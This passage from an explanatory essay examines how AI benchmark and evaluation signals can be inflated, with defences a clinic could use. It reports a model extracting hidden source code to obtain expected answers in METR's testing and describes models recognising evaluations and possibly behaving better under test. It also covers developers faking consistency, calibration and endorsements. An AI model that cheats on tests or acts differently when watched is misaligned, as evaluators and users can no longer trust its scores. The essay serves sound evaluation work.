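The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated variants arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is good. If the variants really differ, some of the gain is real, but it is a gain in the ability to win votes, and voters may prefer a persuasive wrong answer.

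Related variants also share some of their luck, especially if they all answer the same questions. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the best of 27 is on average only about 2√(1 − ρ) standard errors too high. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated ρ for one family of models. They got 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects that way for one of the benchmarks. The exaggeration would then be about 1.5 standard errors in the first case and 0.6 in the second, instead of two. On another leaderboard, 391 of the 394 gaps they examined between neighbouring models were too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even if nobody had selected the best of several variants.

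Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for conversation, which did well on the leaderboard, but released a different model. Meta told *The Verge* that it experimented with different versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The leaderboard's organisers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). VentureBeat reported that Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

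LMArena's leaderboard policy, published that September (LMArena, 2025), still lets developers test several variants privately. But the score of a privately tested model now stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This removes most of the luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. The losing variants' scores remain private, which Willison had objected deprives the community of a valuable signal about how well a developer is doing. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once.

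### Exploiting the scoring

A system can also earn marks in ways the test's designers did not intend. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

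| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three ways of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated have flaws. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are especially informative about the time horizon.

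METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Using several indicators this way is reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the other benchmark scores.

What counts as cheating depends on the intended use. If the clinic's system looks up a pair of drugs in an interaction database during a test, its score is still informative, provided it can use the same database for patients. If it finds the test's answer key online, the score is weak evidence of how well it would do with patients, because it won't have an answer key for them.

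### Behaving differently under test

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) reported that six publicly downloadable models all internally distinguished evaluation from ordinary use. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned (roughly, whether it pursued aims its developers did not want). The model had referred to being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

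A model that recognises a test may still behave as it always does. Recognising a test also doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, so a good result on new questions is still evidence of what it can do. But to be reliably competent, a model must do well in actual use, and one that takes more care during tests could do worse with the clinic's patients.

The system might recognise the benchmark, the repeated questions, the request for confidence figures and the pharmacists' trial as evaluations, and behave better in all of them. This could affect every indicator the clinic collects before it starts relying on the system, whereas contamination may affect only one test. If it did, the indicators would have a common cause, and another test of the same kind would add little. A record of ordinary use avoids the problem only if the system cannot tell which cases somebody will review.

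### Cheap ways to fake the other indicators

Consistency is probably the easiest indicator to fake. A developer can store the system's first answer to each question and return it whenever the question comes up again. Someone might do this innocently, to save computing costs. If the software matches questions by drug name instead of exact wording, paraphrased questions won't reveal the stored answers either. Linked questions are harder to prepare for, because the stored answers about enzymes, doses and blood levels have to agree with each other.

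A developer can fake calibration by estimating the system's average success rate from only a few hundred marked answers and attaching that rate to every answer. Measuring discrimination exposes this, but a slightly better fake would pass. Suppose half the questions concern common pairs, of which the system gets 99% right, and half concern rare pairs, of which it gets 70% right. If the developer attaches each group's success rate to its answers as the confidence, the AUROC is 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 of the best-calibrated agent in the earlier comparison. Within the rare pairs it is 0.5, the same as guessing. The clinic's doctors already knew which pairs were rare, so the confidence figures don't help them decide which rare-pair answers to check.

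An impressive track record can come from easy cases. Suppose a system gets one easy case in 1,000 wrong and one hard case in ten. If its first 1,000 cases are all easy, it has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. If it makes none, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.3% on its error rate, yet 1,000 hard cases would produce about 100 mistakes. Developers can choose the easy cases, but doctors can create the same false impression by asking only what they expect the system to know.

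A developer who wants endorsements can pay experts for them, or ask many experts and quote the few who approve. If one pharmacist in ten would approve a poor system after a short trial, 200 invitations would produce about 20 endorsements. Even if those 20 pharmacists were all honest and independent of one another, their endorsements would mislead a clinic that didn't know about the other 180.

### The cost of faking and the cost of competence

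An indicator is most useful when it is harder to fake than to earn. Benchmark scores can be much easier to fake. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks. The average was 53.27% after training on 13,735 examples that included three copies of the benchmarks, and 61.18% after training on 1.2 million clean examples. Contamination therefore produced more than half the improvement of the larger clean dataset with about 1% as many examples.

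The prospect of being caught makes faking more expensive. Suppose a contract is worth £1 million to a developer, a competent system costs £900,000 to build and a fake costs £50,000. Someone detects a fake with probability q, in which case the developer loses the contract and a further £2 million. The average profit from faking, in millions of pounds, is:

(1 − q) × 1 − 2q − 0.05 = 0.95 − 3q

The honest developer earns £0.1 million, so faking is more profitable unless q is above about 28%. With these invented figures, an audit that missed two thirds of fakes would still deter a developer who cares only about profit, but it would not deter inflation the developer doesn't know about.

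Faking several indicators at once also takes a developer more work, particularly if the clinic uses new questions. Stored answers and memorised tests don't help with questions that have never been asked or published. The easiest way to do well on many unpredictable questions may be to build a system that can answer them.

### What each defence blocks

| Defence | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
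|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Contamination, as long as the questions stay private | Selective reporting and recognition of the test |
| Questions about future events | Memorised answers | Selective reporting and recognition of the test |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | Choosing the best variant or scoring rule afterwards | Contamination and recognition of the test |
| Random audits of real cases | Easy cases and special behaviour under test | Mistakes that the auditor can't recognise |
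| Independent testers | Selective reporting by the developer, and paid endorsements | Contamination of public tests, and the testers' own dependence on the developer |

Test questions are difficult to keep private. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k at first and announced their conditions for releasing it, but to test commercial models they had to send the problems to the developers' servers. They thought developers were unlikely to train on the problems, but still kept a few in reserve in case the rest leaked. The clinic's pharmacist would similarly need some new questions for each round of testing.

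The clinic could rule out leaked answers by recording the system's predictions about a new medicine's interactions before researchers publish their studies, then comparing the predictions with the findings. There would be few such questions, and the developer might replace the system before the answers arrived. A developer could also record predictions from 27 variants and later publicise only the most successful one.

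A plan fixed in advance would prevent evaluators from choosing results to suit their conclusions if it named the variant, the questions and the scoring rule, but it can't fix a poor measure. METR already had a standard rule for counting cheating, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour figure to suit its conclusions, but METR doesn't consider that figure robust either. To find out whether a system has exploited the scoring, someone has to examine how it reached its answers.

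Random audits of real cases are the best defence against a system that behaves differently under test. A pharmacist could check the system's answers for 300 of the clinic's ordinary medication lists, chosen at random after the system had answered them. The system could not treat those lists differently, because nobody had chosen them when it answered. The clinic could run the audit before relying on the system by having it process real lists for a few weeks while the doctors prescribed without seeing its answers. The audit would still miss any mistake that the pharmacist shared, and the clinic would need to repeat it after a major update.

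Independent testers can publish results that a developer would rather not advertise, as METR did when it reported the cheating, but their independence has limits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The clinic could avoid this arrangement by paying the pharmacist itself and agreeing before she starts that she may publish whatever she finds. She would then have no reason to please the developer, although a clinic that had already bought the system might also hope for a good result.
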